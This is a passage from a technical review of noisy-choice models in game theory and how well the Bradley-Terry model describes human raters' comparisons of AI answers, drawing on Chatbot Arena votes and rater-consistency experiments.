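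A different construction works if the noise terms must have the same distribution but can depend on each other. The noise on Down is drawn uniformly from −10 to 10. The noise on Up is the same number plus 2, with 20 subtracted if the result is above 10, so it is also uniform from −10 to 10. Nine times out of ten, Up's noise is 2 higher than Down's, and the player chooses Up even though it pays one unit less. Otherwise Up's noise is 18 lower and the player chooses Down. A wider or narrower range produces other frequencies. Repeating the construction for every player gives a QRE that reproduces the data.

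Haile and colleagues point out that the proof also covers a single person choosing from a menu. They also conclude that if known payoffs place no limit on choices, then choices from one menu reveal nothing about unknown payoffs. If the noise can have any distribution with a mean of zero, a 90% vote for answer A is compatible with raters valuing B more. Inferring value from votes therefore requires an assumption about the noise.

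A reward model that fits its training votes well may therefore be little evidence for the Bradley-Terry model of raters. If a dataset has just two answers for each prompt, the cycle condition can't fail. A fit to such data can show that the network generalizes across prompts, but it provides almost no evidence about the shape of the noise.

Logit QRE is more restrictive than the general version because a single number, λ, must account for every player's choices, but how restrictive it is depends on the game. Haile and colleagues discuss a game from the 1995 paper in which each player has three options. Once λ passes a certain level, logit QRE predicts that each player will almost never choose one of the options. But as λ varies, it allows practically any split between the other two, provided that the Nash option is chosen at least as often as the other. Many theories would probably also predict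 that people avoid the bad option, so a good fit to this game is weak evidence for logit QRE. Haile and colleagues recommend working out what range of behaviour a model allows before treating its fit as a success.

### Tests that compare games

Goeree and colleagues proposed the axioms of regular QRE in response to an early draft of this argument. Researchers can check one of these axioms, monotonicity, within a single game, but Haile and colleagues consider comparisons between games more promising. These comparisons assume invariance, meaning that each player's noise has the same distribution in every game of the series.

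Early studies rarely tested invariance. Researchers usually estimated a new λ for each version of a game, and the best value changed as players gained experience. Goeree and colleagues tested a fixed noise distribution in a 2002 study of auctions and rejected it. Camerer and colleagues also found that one distribution predicted poorly across the games they analysed. But in a 1999 study of the traveler's dilemma, in which two people make competing claims for money, a single distribution accounted for how behaviour changed with the payoffs.

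Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test that assumes invariance but not a particular noise distribution. The idea follows from the description of noisy choice as maximizing expected payoff minus a cost that depends only on the choice probabilities. Let u be a player's expected payoffs in one game and p the player's probabilities, let u′ and p′ be the same quantities in another game, and let C be the cost. Because p is the best choice in the first game and p′ in the second,

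$$\sum_a p(a)u(a) - C(p) \ge \sum_a p'(a)u(a) - C(p')$$

$$\sum_a p'(a)u'(a) - C(p') \ge \sum_a p(a)u'(a) - C(p)$$

Adding the two lines cancels the costs and leaves

$$\sum_a \big[u'(a)-u(a)\big]\big[p'(a)-p(a)\big] \ge 0$$

On balance, choices must move towards the options whose payoffs have improved most. Similar inequalities apply to cycles of three or more games.

Melo and colleagues recruited 96 students in California to play card-matching games with three options, 1, 2 and Joker. Each session used two or more of four games, which differed only in the row player's payoffs. Partners changed every round, and each student played in both roles. When the researchers pooled all subjects, they clearly rejected quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Their test statistic, which measures the total size of the violations, was 68.2, well above the 5% critical value of 30.0. All of the violations came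 from the row player's choices.

Two of the games show what went wrong. They differ only in Row's payoff when both players choose card 1, which is 10 points in one game and 20 in the other. The table gives each card's average payoff against Column's actual choices and how often Row chose that card.

| Row's card | Average payoff with 10 | Average payoff with 20 | Chosen with 10 | Chosen with 20 |
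|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 17.8 | 27% | 47% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 35% | 22% |
| Joker | 17.3 | 17.3 | 38% | 31% |

The higher payoff attracted Row players to card 1. Column players responded by choosing their own card 1 more often, which made card 2 the best choice for Row. But Row players chose card 2 less often than before, and less often than either of their other cards. The sum in the inequality is about −0.09, when it should be zero or more. Row players apparently noticed the change in their own payoffs but underestimated its effect on Column players. Column players responded sensibly to Row, choosing higher-paying cards more often.

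The results for individuals were more favourable. Melo and colleagues tested each subject separately, using the subject's own choices in the opposite role as a proxy for their beliefs about opponents. They rejected noisy response for 29 of the 96 subjects at the 5% level. When they used the beliefs that subjects reported, they rejected it for 5 of 59 subjects as Row and 10 of 61 as Column. Failure to reject is weak support, though, because subjects played only 10 or 20 rounds of each game. The average subject violated 42% of the inequalities, so many may have passed because there were too few data to rule out chance. The tests also check only whether a person responds sensibly to some belief about others, not whether play is in equilibrium.

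### Why pooled data look worse

Differences between people can make a group violate a model that every member follows. Suppose half of a population has a precision of 0.2 and the other half a precision of 5. If one option is better by 0.5, the population chooses it 72% of the time. If it is better by 2, the population chooses it 80% of the time, because the imprecise half still does little better than chance. A single logit curve that matches the 72% figure would predict 98% instead of 80%. If a developer pooled votes from careful and careless raters who agreed about what makes an answer good, the fitted rewards would understate large differences in quality relative to small ones for the same reason.

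Hoelzemann and colleagues found this pattern in their matching pennies data. They estimated the noise distribution from the choices rather than assuming it was logistic. Compared with a logistic distribution, it had more small errors, more very large ones and fewer in between. They also estimated that participants were roughly risk-neutral for payoffs up to about €40, so risk aversion played little part.

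The researchers rejected QRE for the whole group even with these flexible assumptions. The test statistic, which would average about 6 if QRE were exactly right, fell from 246 with logistic noise and risk neutrality to 94 with both assumptions relaxed. But 20,000 choices are enough to detect small errors, and a model with small errors can still be useful. On a scale where coin-flipping scores zero and a flexible statistical description of the data scores 100%, QRE with an estimated noise distribution scored above 90%. It also predicted well when the researchers fitted it to half of the participants and tested it on the rest.

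They then tested whether each participant responded noisily to what opponents actually did. Assuming logistic noise and risk neutrality, they rejected this for 70% of participants. Relaxing one assumption lowered the figure to about 50%, and relaxing both lowered it to 30%. These results support the model more strongly than those of the card-matching study. In simulations with the same number of choices per person, the test detected players with wrong beliefs about their opponents at least 94% of the time, and wrongly rejected 8% to 13% of players who fitted the model. Most participants therefore behaved as if they had a fair idea of what their opponents would do, at least over 200 rounds of very similar games.

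The estimates also showed that participants acted as if the option at the top of the screen paid about €3 (6% of the largest possible payoff) more than it did. Averaging doesn't remove this kind of bias, and most applications of QRE rule it out by assuming that the noise has a mean of zero.

### Steps of reasoning

In level-k models, players still respond to their beliefs, either exactly or with noise, but those beliefs come from a limited number of steps of reasoning instead of from equilibrium. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player responds to the belief that everyone else is level 0, a level-2 player to the belief that everyone else is level 1, and so on. In the following game, each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

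| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 20 | 30, 7 |
| B | 34, 5 | 12, 2 |

A level-1 Row expects Column to play C and D equally often. A then gives Row 25 on average and B gives 23, so Row prefers A. A level-2 Row works out that Column does better with C whatever Row does, and therefore prefers B, which gives Row 34 against C. The pair (B, C) is also the Nash equilibrium.

With a precision of 0.2, a level-1 Row chooses B 40% of the time, and a level-2 Row who expects a similarly noisy Column chooses it 85% of the time. Row chooses B 76% of the time in the logit QRE with the same precision, and so does a population with one level-1 player for every four level-2 players. Researchers can't tell from Row's choices in this game whether players have correct beliefs or are a mixture of shallow reasoners, so they need many games or direct questions about beliefs.

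### Thousands of games

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind. A computer program generated 1,208 games with two players and two options each, with payoffs from 1 to 50 points. Counting each game once from each player's side gives 2,416 decision problems, 17 times as many as in the largest earlier collection. Of the 4,900 people recruited in the United States through Prolific, an online platform, 4,673 finished. Each of them made one choice in 20 different games, against a new opponent every time, for a total of 93,460 decisions. They saw no results until the end, when one game determined a bonus of up to 50 cents.

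Zhu and colleagues wanted to know how much of the predictable part of people's behaviour each theory captures. They trained a neural network to predict from the payoffs alone how often people would choose each option, then used its accuracy as the practical upper limit. The completeness of a model is

$$\frac{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{network}}}$$

where E is the prediction error and "random" means predicting an even split in every game. If the error is 0.10 for random prediction, 0.04 for a model and 0.02 for the network, the model's completeness is 75%. The researchers tested every model on games that they had not used to fit it.

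| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level-1 reasoning with noisy response and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level-2 reasoning, with noise that varies between games | 96% |
| A mixture of levels, with levels and noise that vary between games | 97% |

A model with noise, risk aversion and a single step of reasoning thus accounts for most of what the network can predict. To improve on this, the researchers used a second kind of network to set the player's precision in each game from that game's payoffs. In the models at the bottom of the table, networks also set how precise the player expects the opponent to be. The researchers kept the same formula for turning beliefs and precision into choices.

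Despite their flexibility, the networks have to predict the noise in each new game from its payoffs and can't adjust it to match the choices. This weakens the objection of Haile and colleagues that noise can explain anything. The gain from 82% to 96% is therefore evidence that precision varies between games in a regular way. Completeness is still relative to a particular network, and a better one might reveal more that the theories don't explain.

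The study provides much less support for QRE as an equilibrium theory. The best models in the study assume one or two steps of reasoning, or a mixture, instead of correct beliefs. The study also includes only games with at least one Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, so it leaves out matching pennies, where QRE had its best-known successes.

### What makes a game noisy?

The same difference in average payoff can be easy or hard to see. If one option pays 21 in either case and the other pays 20, the first is obviously better. If one pays 30 or 12 and the other pays 11 or 29, the averages are still 21 and 20, but finding the better option takes arithmetic.

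Zhu and colleagues summarized such difficulties in a complexity index. They looked for features of each game's payoffs that predicted the precision their model had estimated for that game, and they used a statistical method that discards features of little value. The index includes how many steps of reasoning the equilibrium requires, whether the equilibrium is the outcome with the best payoffs, how awkward the trade-offs between options are, how much payoffs vary, and how unequal they are between players. Anyone can calculate the index from the payoffs without observing any choices.

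If the index measures difficulty, people should take longer and feel less certain in games that score higher. In the main experiment, the correlation between the index and response time was 0.21. A second, preregistered experiment used 500 new games and had 1,008 participants. After each choice, participants moved a slider to show how certain they were that it was their best decision. The index had a correlation of 0.23 with response time and 0.24 with uncertainty. A given difference in expected payoff also influenced people's choices less in the more complex games.

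These correlations are modest, since a correlation of 0.24 means the index accounts for about 6% of the variation in average uncertainty between games. But the index was built from choices alone, so its links to time and confidence are independent evidence that some of the noise comes from difficulty.

Varying difficulty also complicates the earlier rejections of QRE. The tests by Melo and colleagues and by Hoelzemann and colleagues assume that noise stays the same from game to game, so noisy players with correct beliefs could fail them if some games were harder. This is less of a concern in the matching pennies experiment, where every game had the same structure and only two numbers changed.

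### What people believe about their opponents

Asking players what they expect is the most direct way to separate noisy choice from wrong beliefs. In *S Equilibrium*, Goeree and García-Pola (2023) did this with 141 participants in 13 games, in which two or three players each chose among three options. Participants estimated how likely an opponent was to choose each option, were paid more for accurate estimates, and saw their opponents' choices after every round.

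Participants chose the option that was best given their stated beliefs 64% of the time, the second-best 26% and the worst 11%. This is good evidence for noisy response because it doesn't depend on any theory of what players believe. Stated beliefs may be imprecise, so the figures probably include some mistakes in reporting beliefs as well as in choosing.

People seem to think that others are less predictable than they really are. In all 13 games, the average belief about others' choices differed significantly from the average choice, and participants underestimated how often others would choose the most popular option. In one game, 91% of choices were the same, but the average participant expected only 56%.

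Two other studies had similar results. In one of the models fitted by Zhu and colleagues, players' own precision averaged 9.28, while the precision they attributed to opponents averaged 1.09. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009) developed two versions of QRE for players who differ in precision. In heterogeneous QRE, everyone knows the true distribution of precision in the population. In truncated QRE, players underestimate how precise others are. Experiments designed to distinguish the two versions found significant evidence that choices are noisy but respond to payoffs and, in some games, that players differ in precision and underestimate others' precision.

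Rogers and colleagues also proved that the cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of truncated QRE. Cognitive hierarchy resembles level-k, except that each player expects a mixture of all lower levels instead of only the level just below. In the earlier example, if level-1 players make no errors, a level-2 Row who thinks 40% of opponents are level 0 and 60% are level 1 would expect C 80% of the time. QRE and models with limited reasoning are therefore not strict alternatives, since they can share the same noisy response and differ in how accurately players judge each other.

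Level-k describes beliefs poorly. Only 3.7% of the beliefs in Goeree and García-Pola's experiment matched any level. The theory can also be as hard to refute as QRE. If level-1 players choose A and level-2 players choose B, a researcher free to set the share of each level can match any frequency of A. Researchers often avoid this by assuming that levels follow a Poisson distribution, which has one free parameter.

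### A case where equilibrium fails

One of Goeree and García-Pola's games shows how requiring correct beliefs can rule out choices that people make. Both players have the same three options, and the table gives a player's payoff for each combination.

| Own choice | Other chooses R | Other chooses B | Other chooses Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Y | 80 | 100 | 40 |

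Participants chose B 88% of the time and R and Y 6% each. B cannot be the most common choice in a regular QRE where both players use the same probabilities. If B were the most common choice, Y would pay more than R, so players would choose Y more often than R. But B pays more than Y only when opponents choose R more often than Y, so Y would also pay more than B. Players would then choose Y more often than B, which contradicts the assumption that B is the most common choice.

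Goeree and García-Pola conclude that the assumption of correct beliefs must be dropped. On average, participants thought that opponents would choose R 25% of the time, B 52% and Y 23%. B is the best response to those beliefs, but its expected payoff is only 0.4 points higher than Y's (81.6 against 81.2). An ordinary logit player who chose B nine times out of ten for such a small gain would almost never make a mistake when the difference in payoffs was larger. Wrong beliefs therefore explain why B can be the most common choice, but not why so many participants chose it. They may have had a separate reason, such as the 100 points that both players receive when they both choose B.

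Their proposed replacement, S equilibrium, has weaker requirements. A player must choose the best option most often and any worse option at most ε times as often, where ε is a number between zero and one. The player's beliefs about opponents can be wrong as long as they imply the same best option as the opponents' actual behaviour. About 78% of the stated beliefs met this requirement.

S equilibrium predicts a range of behaviour instead of exact probabilities. Because a theory can always capture more data by allowing a wider range, Goeree and García-Pola subtracted the share of all possible outcomes that a theory allows from the share of observations it captures. With a single ε for all games, S equilibrium captured 58% of observations while allowing 5% of outcomes. All regular QREs together captured 59% but allowed 21%, and level-k with any mixture of levels captured 42% and allowed 12%.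 In separate tests of the one-parameter versions, they rejected logit QRE in 9 of the 13 games and level-k in 7. They chose several of the games to expose weaknesses in those theories, so these counts don't show how often either would fail in a representative set.

### From players to raters

Raters face no opponent, so players' incorrect beliefs about each other are not an argument against a noisy-choice model of raters. But QRE's successes in matching pennies depend partly on how players react to each other, so they don't directly support the Bradley-Terry model either.

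The most relevant evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues' experiments, in which online workers made a series of quick, unfamiliar decisions without feedback, much as many raters do. The workers' precision depended on the problem, which fits Xing's argument that raters' precision varies from pair to pair. Response times and stated confidence may help a developer identify difficult comparisons, but their correlations in games were about 0.2, so they would probably be more useful for averages over many comparisons than for correcting a single vote.

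Position effects may also carry over to raters. Suppose whichever answer comes first gets a bonus of 0.5 in a rater's judgment. With a precision of 1, the rater chooses the first of two equally good answers 62% of the time. Showing each answer first half the time restores an even split. If one answer is better by 1 unit, the rater chooses it 72% of the time on average across both orders, close to the 73% expected without the bias. Randomizing the order therefore removes most of the effect of this kind of bias, but it can't remove a bias towards something in the answer itself, such as length.

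Haile and colleagues also describe a test for single choosers that a developer could apply to raters. It builds on work by the economists Henry Block and Jacob Marschak and the psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne, and varies the menu instead of the payoffs. If values and noise don't depend on the menu, removing one answer can't make raters choose any of the remaining answers less often. If raters chose A 50% of the time from a menu of A, B and C, but only 45% of the time after C was removed, no random utility model with fixed values and noise could explain both results, even one with correlated noise.

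Estimates of λ from games don't carry over to raters, and the causes of error are partly different. A player sees the exact payoffs and, with enough thought, can find the best response to a given belief, but extra time doesn't help a rater who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer.

Because Zhu and colleagues knew the payoffs, they could also tell a difficult choice from an unimportant one, which isn't possible from raters' votes alone. A developer could do the same on some test pairs by creating the difference in quality, for example by inserting a factual error into a copy of a correct answer and checking how often raters notice it.

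## Do people's comparisons of AI answers fit the Bradley-Terry model?

Testing the Bradley-Terry model requires at least three answers, or three language models, that people have compared with one another. In 2026, Xing ran such a test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes departed from Bradley-Terry by more than chance would explain, but not by much. Xing also gave a theoretical reason to expect a misfit: raters examine some comparisons more carefully than others.

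### Close answers and hidden differences

In Xing's model, the log odds of preferring A to B are

$$\ell(A,B) = h_{AB} + b_{AB}\,(R_A - R_B)$$

where R is the value a rater would give an answer after considering everything relevant. The multiplier $b_{AB}$ is the rater's precision on this pair, which Xing calls attention. The term $h_{AB}$ is a default tendency, a pull towards one answer that has nothing to do with which is better, such as a habit of picking the first or the longer one. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which h is zero and b is the same for every pair. Xing assumes this equation. Rational inattention suggests its form but doesn't strictly imply it.

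Under this model, a nearly even vote can mean that two answers are similar in quality or that raters have trouble telling which is better. Suppose that on one prompt, A is better than B by 0.1 units and raters have a precision of 2. On another, A is better by 2 units, but only because B misstates a fact in its sixth paragraph, and raters have a precision of 0.1. The log odds of choosing A are 0.2 in both cases, so 55% of raters choose it. A Bradley-Terry fit gives both pairs a reward gap of 0.2, and a model tuned with τ = 1 and an even reference policy gives the worse answer 45% of the time on both prompts. This hardly matters on the first prompt, but on the second the model repeats the false statement almost half the time. Xing argues that the comparisons that matter most for safety are often of the second kind, because a misleading answer can be fluent and a harmful plan can look helpful.

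A good fit to the Bradley-Terry model doesn't show that the rewards are right, because raters' default tendencies can distort rewards without worsening the fit. Suppose precision is 1 on every pair and raters habitually favour any long answer over any short one by 1.5 units. A short answer that is better than a long one by 1 unit then gets a reward 0.5 lower than the long one's. Bradley-Terry still fits these votes perfectly, because the habit has the same effect as adding 1.5 units of value to every long answer.

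### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Varying attention spoils the fit and can also reverse the ranking. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, with no default tendencies. The log odds in favour of the better answer are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. This could happen if B and C have the same layout and differ in one obvious place, while A takes a different approach that is hard to compare with either.

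For small ε, the logistic curve is nearly straight, so fitting Bradley-Terry to equal numbers of votes on each pair amounts to a least-squares problem. Fix C's reward at zero and call the other two $r_A$ and $r_B$. The best fit satisfies

$$2r_A - r_B = 2\varepsilon, \qquad 2r_B - r_A = 4\varepsilon$$

which gives $r_A = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and $r_B = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$. The second-best answer gets the highest reward, although a majority of raters chose the better answer in every comparison.

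The reversal also occurs when ε is larger. The table shows the exact fit for ε = 0.4.

| Comparison | Difference in value | Precision | Raters who choose the better answer | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

With equal votes on each pair, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their average win rates. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, because B beats C by a wide margin, so the model ranks B above A. More votes would not correct this mistake. With τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, reward maximization produces B 77% of the time and A 23%. The regularized equilibrium of the preference game produces A 62% of the time, B 31% and C 7%, because the equilibrium depends on how each answer does against the policy's usual output, which rarely includes C.

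### What votes can't separate

A more flexible reward model wouldn't solve the problem, because votes alone aren't enough to separate value, attention and default tendencies. A vote share determines only the product of precision and the gap in value, even when raters have no default tendencies. When they do have them, we can't tell from the vote share which answer is better. For example, if 70% of raters choose A over B, B could still be better by 1, with a precision of 1 and a default tendency of 1.85 towards A. Xing proves that any set of values fits any set of vote shares if the default tendencies can vary freely.

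Even without default tendencies, votes determine only the order of the values if precision varies from pair to pair. The votes in the table fit values of 2, 1 and 0, but they fit 100, 99 and 0 equally well if the precisions are different. If precision is the same on every pair, the votes determine the values up to an overall scale. Varying precision can't produce circular majorities, because without a default tendency the better answer always gets at least half the votes. A genuine circle would therefore point to default tendencies or to disagreement among raters.

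A developer can measure raters' default tendency to favour an answer because of its position. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Bradley-Terry with a term for the order in which answers appear. If raters choose A 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the log odds of choosing A are 0.85 and 0. Half the difference, 0.42, is the advantage of coming first, and the average, also 0.42, is A's advantage apart from order.

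Low attention also makes votes less informative. Suppose a developer wants to know whether A is better than B by Δ or worse by the same amount. If there is no default tendency and bΔ is small, A's expected share of the votes is ½ + bΔ/4 in the first case and ½ − bΔ/4 in the second. Over n votes, the expected totals differ by nbΔ/2, while chance moves each total by about √n/2. The difference stands out only when √n is well above 1/(bΔ), so the number of votes needed grows as

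$$n \sim \frac{1}{(b\,\Delta)^2}$$

When bΔ is 0.2, for example, majority voting needs about 270 votes to pick the better answer 95% of the time. Halving attention raises this to about 1,080. Xing proves that any method would need at least 81 votes in the first case, and that the minimum also roughly quadruples when attention is halved.

Statisticians often collect more data where votes are most evenly split, because in the ordinary logistic model those votes give the most information about the gap between the two answers. Under Xing's model, this can waste effort. If raters have a precision of zero on some pair, their votes are coin tosses, and even a million of them would not show which answer is better.

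### The Chatbot Arena test

Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 language models and dropped the ties, which were about 31% of the votes. Xing then kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest group of models connected by these pairs had 32 models, with 15,001 votes on 74 pairs.

The test splits the observed log odds into a part that a set of scores, one for each model, can reproduce, and a cyclic part, which is left over because the log odds don't sum to zero around loops. In the three-answer example, the observed log odds are ε, ε and 5ε, and the fitted gaps are −0.67ε, 2.67ε and 3.33ε, so the two differ by 1.67ε for each pair. The squared differences add up to 8.3ε² and the squared log odds to 27ε², so the cyclic share is 31%.

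In the Arena data, the cyclic share was 4.2%, after weighting each pair by its votes. Some of this must be chance, because no finite set of votes matches the underlying probabilities exactly. To find out how much, Xing fitted Bradley-Terry to the data, simulated new votes from the fitted model 2,000 times and calculated the share each time. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and 95% of them were below 3.5%. Only 0.8% were as high as the real share (p = 0.008). A separate test based on how well the model predicted the votes gave a similar p-value (0.007).

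The result also held when Xing required at least 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or at least 200 (p = 0.008). It weakened when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model. The p-value rose to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess was no longer significant when Xing also included pairs with fewer votes. Xing suggests that the many ties weakened the signal by pulling every vote share towards one half.

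Leaving out ties discards a substantial share of the votes on such platforms. In the votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% were ties and another 17.0% said that both answers were bad. "Both are bad" votes became more common over time. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and the interface, the study attributes the remaining rise to higher standards among voters. The basic Bradley-Terry model can't represent such votes. If standards rise, voters who would once have picked one of two answers may call both bad, which removes the comparison from the model's data even though the answers' relative quality hasn't changed.

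### Real but small

The misfit is small by most measures. Xing found that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict the votes worse than the observed vote shares do by 0.0034 bits per vote, where a completely unpredictable vote carries 1 bit. Part of this loss is due to chance, and a rough correction reduces it to about 0.0013 bits. For fairly close votes, this corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points in the predicted share. By comparison, the loss in the three-answer example with ε = 0.4 is 0.06 bits. No single loop of three models stood out either, given how many Xing examined.

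Bradley-Terry does much worse in some other fields. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) compared it with a more flexible model on matches in the computer game StarCraft II and professional tennis. In StarCraft, the flexible model predicted 76.6% of winners, against 71.3% for Bradley-Terry. The estimated StarCraft win rates also violated a form of transitivity in 70% of groups of three players. In tennis, Bradley-Terry was slightly better, at 65.8% against 65.2%. The Arena votes seem closer to the tennis results, although the studies measured misfit differently.

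Bradley-Terry therefore looks like a good approximation for ranking language models by popularity. Tuning is more sensitive to errors because it divides log odds by τ. An error of 2 percentage points near an even vote is about 0.085 in log odds. At τ = 0.1 it becomes 0.85, enough to make a policy that should choose evenly between two answers give one of them 70% of the time. The Arena test can't show whether errors of this size occur between answers to a single prompt.

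The test pools votes on many prompts from many people, and pooling can create a misfit where none existed. Suppose three models are equally good on half of all prompts and have scores of 4, 2 and 0 on the rest. Bradley-Terry fits each half exactly. In the pooled votes, the first model beats the second 69% of the time, and the second beats the third 69% of the time. Bradley-Terry then predicts that the first will beat the third 83% of the time, but it does so only 74% of the time. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* that disagreement between people can have the same effect, even when each person is consistent. Xing therefore describes the result as consistent with varying attention but not unique evidence for it.

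Pooling prompts can also hide a misfit, because if raters' choices form a loop in one direction on some prompts (A over B, B over C, C over A) and in the opposite direction on others, the two cancel. The data cover only 74 of the 496 possible pairs among the 32 models, and the website chose which models to match.

### Several answers to one prompt

A closer test for reward models would use many votes on several answers to the same prompt. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, came close with 20 graduate-level raters and a sample of 50 questions. Each question had six answers, and raters judged all 15 pairs in both orders. The answers to easy questions came from six models of very different ability, while the answers to hard questions all came from one model.

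The two orders gave conflicting results for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard pairs. The researchers also counted how many of the 30 judgments on each question would have to change to make a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. The average was 2.2 for easy questions and 6.5 for hard ones. Conflicting pairs account for about 2.2 of these changes on easy questions and 5.0 on hard ones, because each such pair requires at least one change. That leaves at most about 1.5 changes per hard question for contradictions between different pairs, such as circular preferences, and random choices between nearly equal answers would produce some of those too.

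Feng and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, but to different people. The conflicts therefore combine mistakes, disagreement between people and position effects, so they don't measure how often one person is inconsistent.

Finding no significant circularity would not show that preferences are transitive, because there may be too few votes to detect a violation. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) develops a test that instead assumes weak stochastic transitivity is false and looks for strong enough evidence to reject that assumption. This condition is much weaker than Bradley-Terry. It requires only that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 60 of 100 votes. The test statistic is 4.03, just short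 of the 4.23 needed at the 5% level, so even these three consistent majorities are not enough to establish the condition.

Preference datasets rarely have that many votes on one pair. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a dataset with 2,582 prompts that were each judged by at least ten people, enough to show disagreement on individual prompts. But with ten votes on each of three pairs, the sum of the log odds around a loop has a standard deviation of about 1.1 from chance alone. In the three-answer example, the sum is 2 when ε is 0.4, so even a misfit large enough to reverse a ranking would be hard to detect on one prompt. Researchers would have to combine evidence from many prompts by measuring the size of each loop's sum and ignoring its sign.

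### Agreement between raters

Two raters agree much more often on some tasks than on others. In *TaP* (2025), raters agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs of answers, while earlier projects had reported 60% to 75%. When raters in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, they agreed only 56% of the time. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three raters compared replies in emotional conversations, and any two of them agreed 49% to 63% of the time. If all pairs were equally contested, 80% agreement would mean that raters split about 89 to 11 on each pair, and 56% agreement would mean they split about 67 to 33.

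These percentages depend heavily on how researchers treat ties. Two people who compared AI-generated research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite sides 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one declared a tie and the other picked a side. A study that removed ties or forced a choice could report a very different agreement rate from the same opinions.

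Some researchers measure agreement between raters with a coefficient that is 0 when raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged 400 pairs of answers about dementia care, and the coefficient was 0.52. In *AttuneBench*, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.23, so one pair of raters agreed no more often than expected by chance.

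Bradley-Terry can represent any split of votes on a single pair, so low agreement among raters is not evidence against the model. But when agreement is low, each vote carries little information about what other people would prefer.

### Agreement with oneself

Having the same people repeat comparisons helps separate mistakes from disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about them, and the other without. Three days later, they judged some of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%), the rate expected if people have fixed preferences but mistakenly choose the other answer 20% of the time.

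People who had called one answer "much better" chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". Bradley-Terry predicts this pattern, since larger gaps should produce more consistent choices. But the two groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons, so a difference this large could easily be chance. Participants could also declare a tie the second time, so some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer.

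Raters may be more consistent when the question is more definite. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Staying within one point is a looser standard than making the same choice twice, but the result suggests that some of the inconsistency in preference data comes from raters having to decide what "better" means.

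Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if their choices were swapped. Fifty people picked the better of two AI answers and then explained why. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as their choice. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of 200 such trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected.

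The experiment is weaker evidence about votes than the 91% figure suggests. Participants had voted before the swap, so the result doesn't show that they would vote differently if asked again. Some participants who didn't report a swap still gave explanations that matched their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Another of Wu's results is more relevant to Bradley-Terry. Participants' choices matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, only 56% of the time. A reward model fitted to one group's votes on those pairs would therefore predict the other group's votes poorly, however well it fitted the first group's.

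### What response times add

People's precision is easier to measure when the experimenter knows the right answer. Xing reanalysed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the size of every difference. The pooled choices followed a logistic curve with a precision of 1.14 per step of difference, but individual precision ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. When one bar was one step closer to the target, the least precise person would choose it about 61% of the time and the most precise about 94%.

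This sixfold range shows that precision can differ greatly between people even on a simple task, just as it differed between games of different complexity. The range may partly reflect eyesight or effort, since precision includes anything that makes choices follow value more closely. If careful and careless raters judge different pairs in a preference dataset, precision will differ between pairs, which is the condition that produced the reversed ranking.

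In the experiment, the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when they differed most. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, because large and small differences favoured each side equally often. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. That is not much for one trial, but votes on AI answers usually provide only one choice per pair, which can't provide this information.

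People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. An extra second of looking was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing that bar, almost as much as one step of real difference. This resembles a default tendency, but people may also look longer at an option because they are about to choose it.

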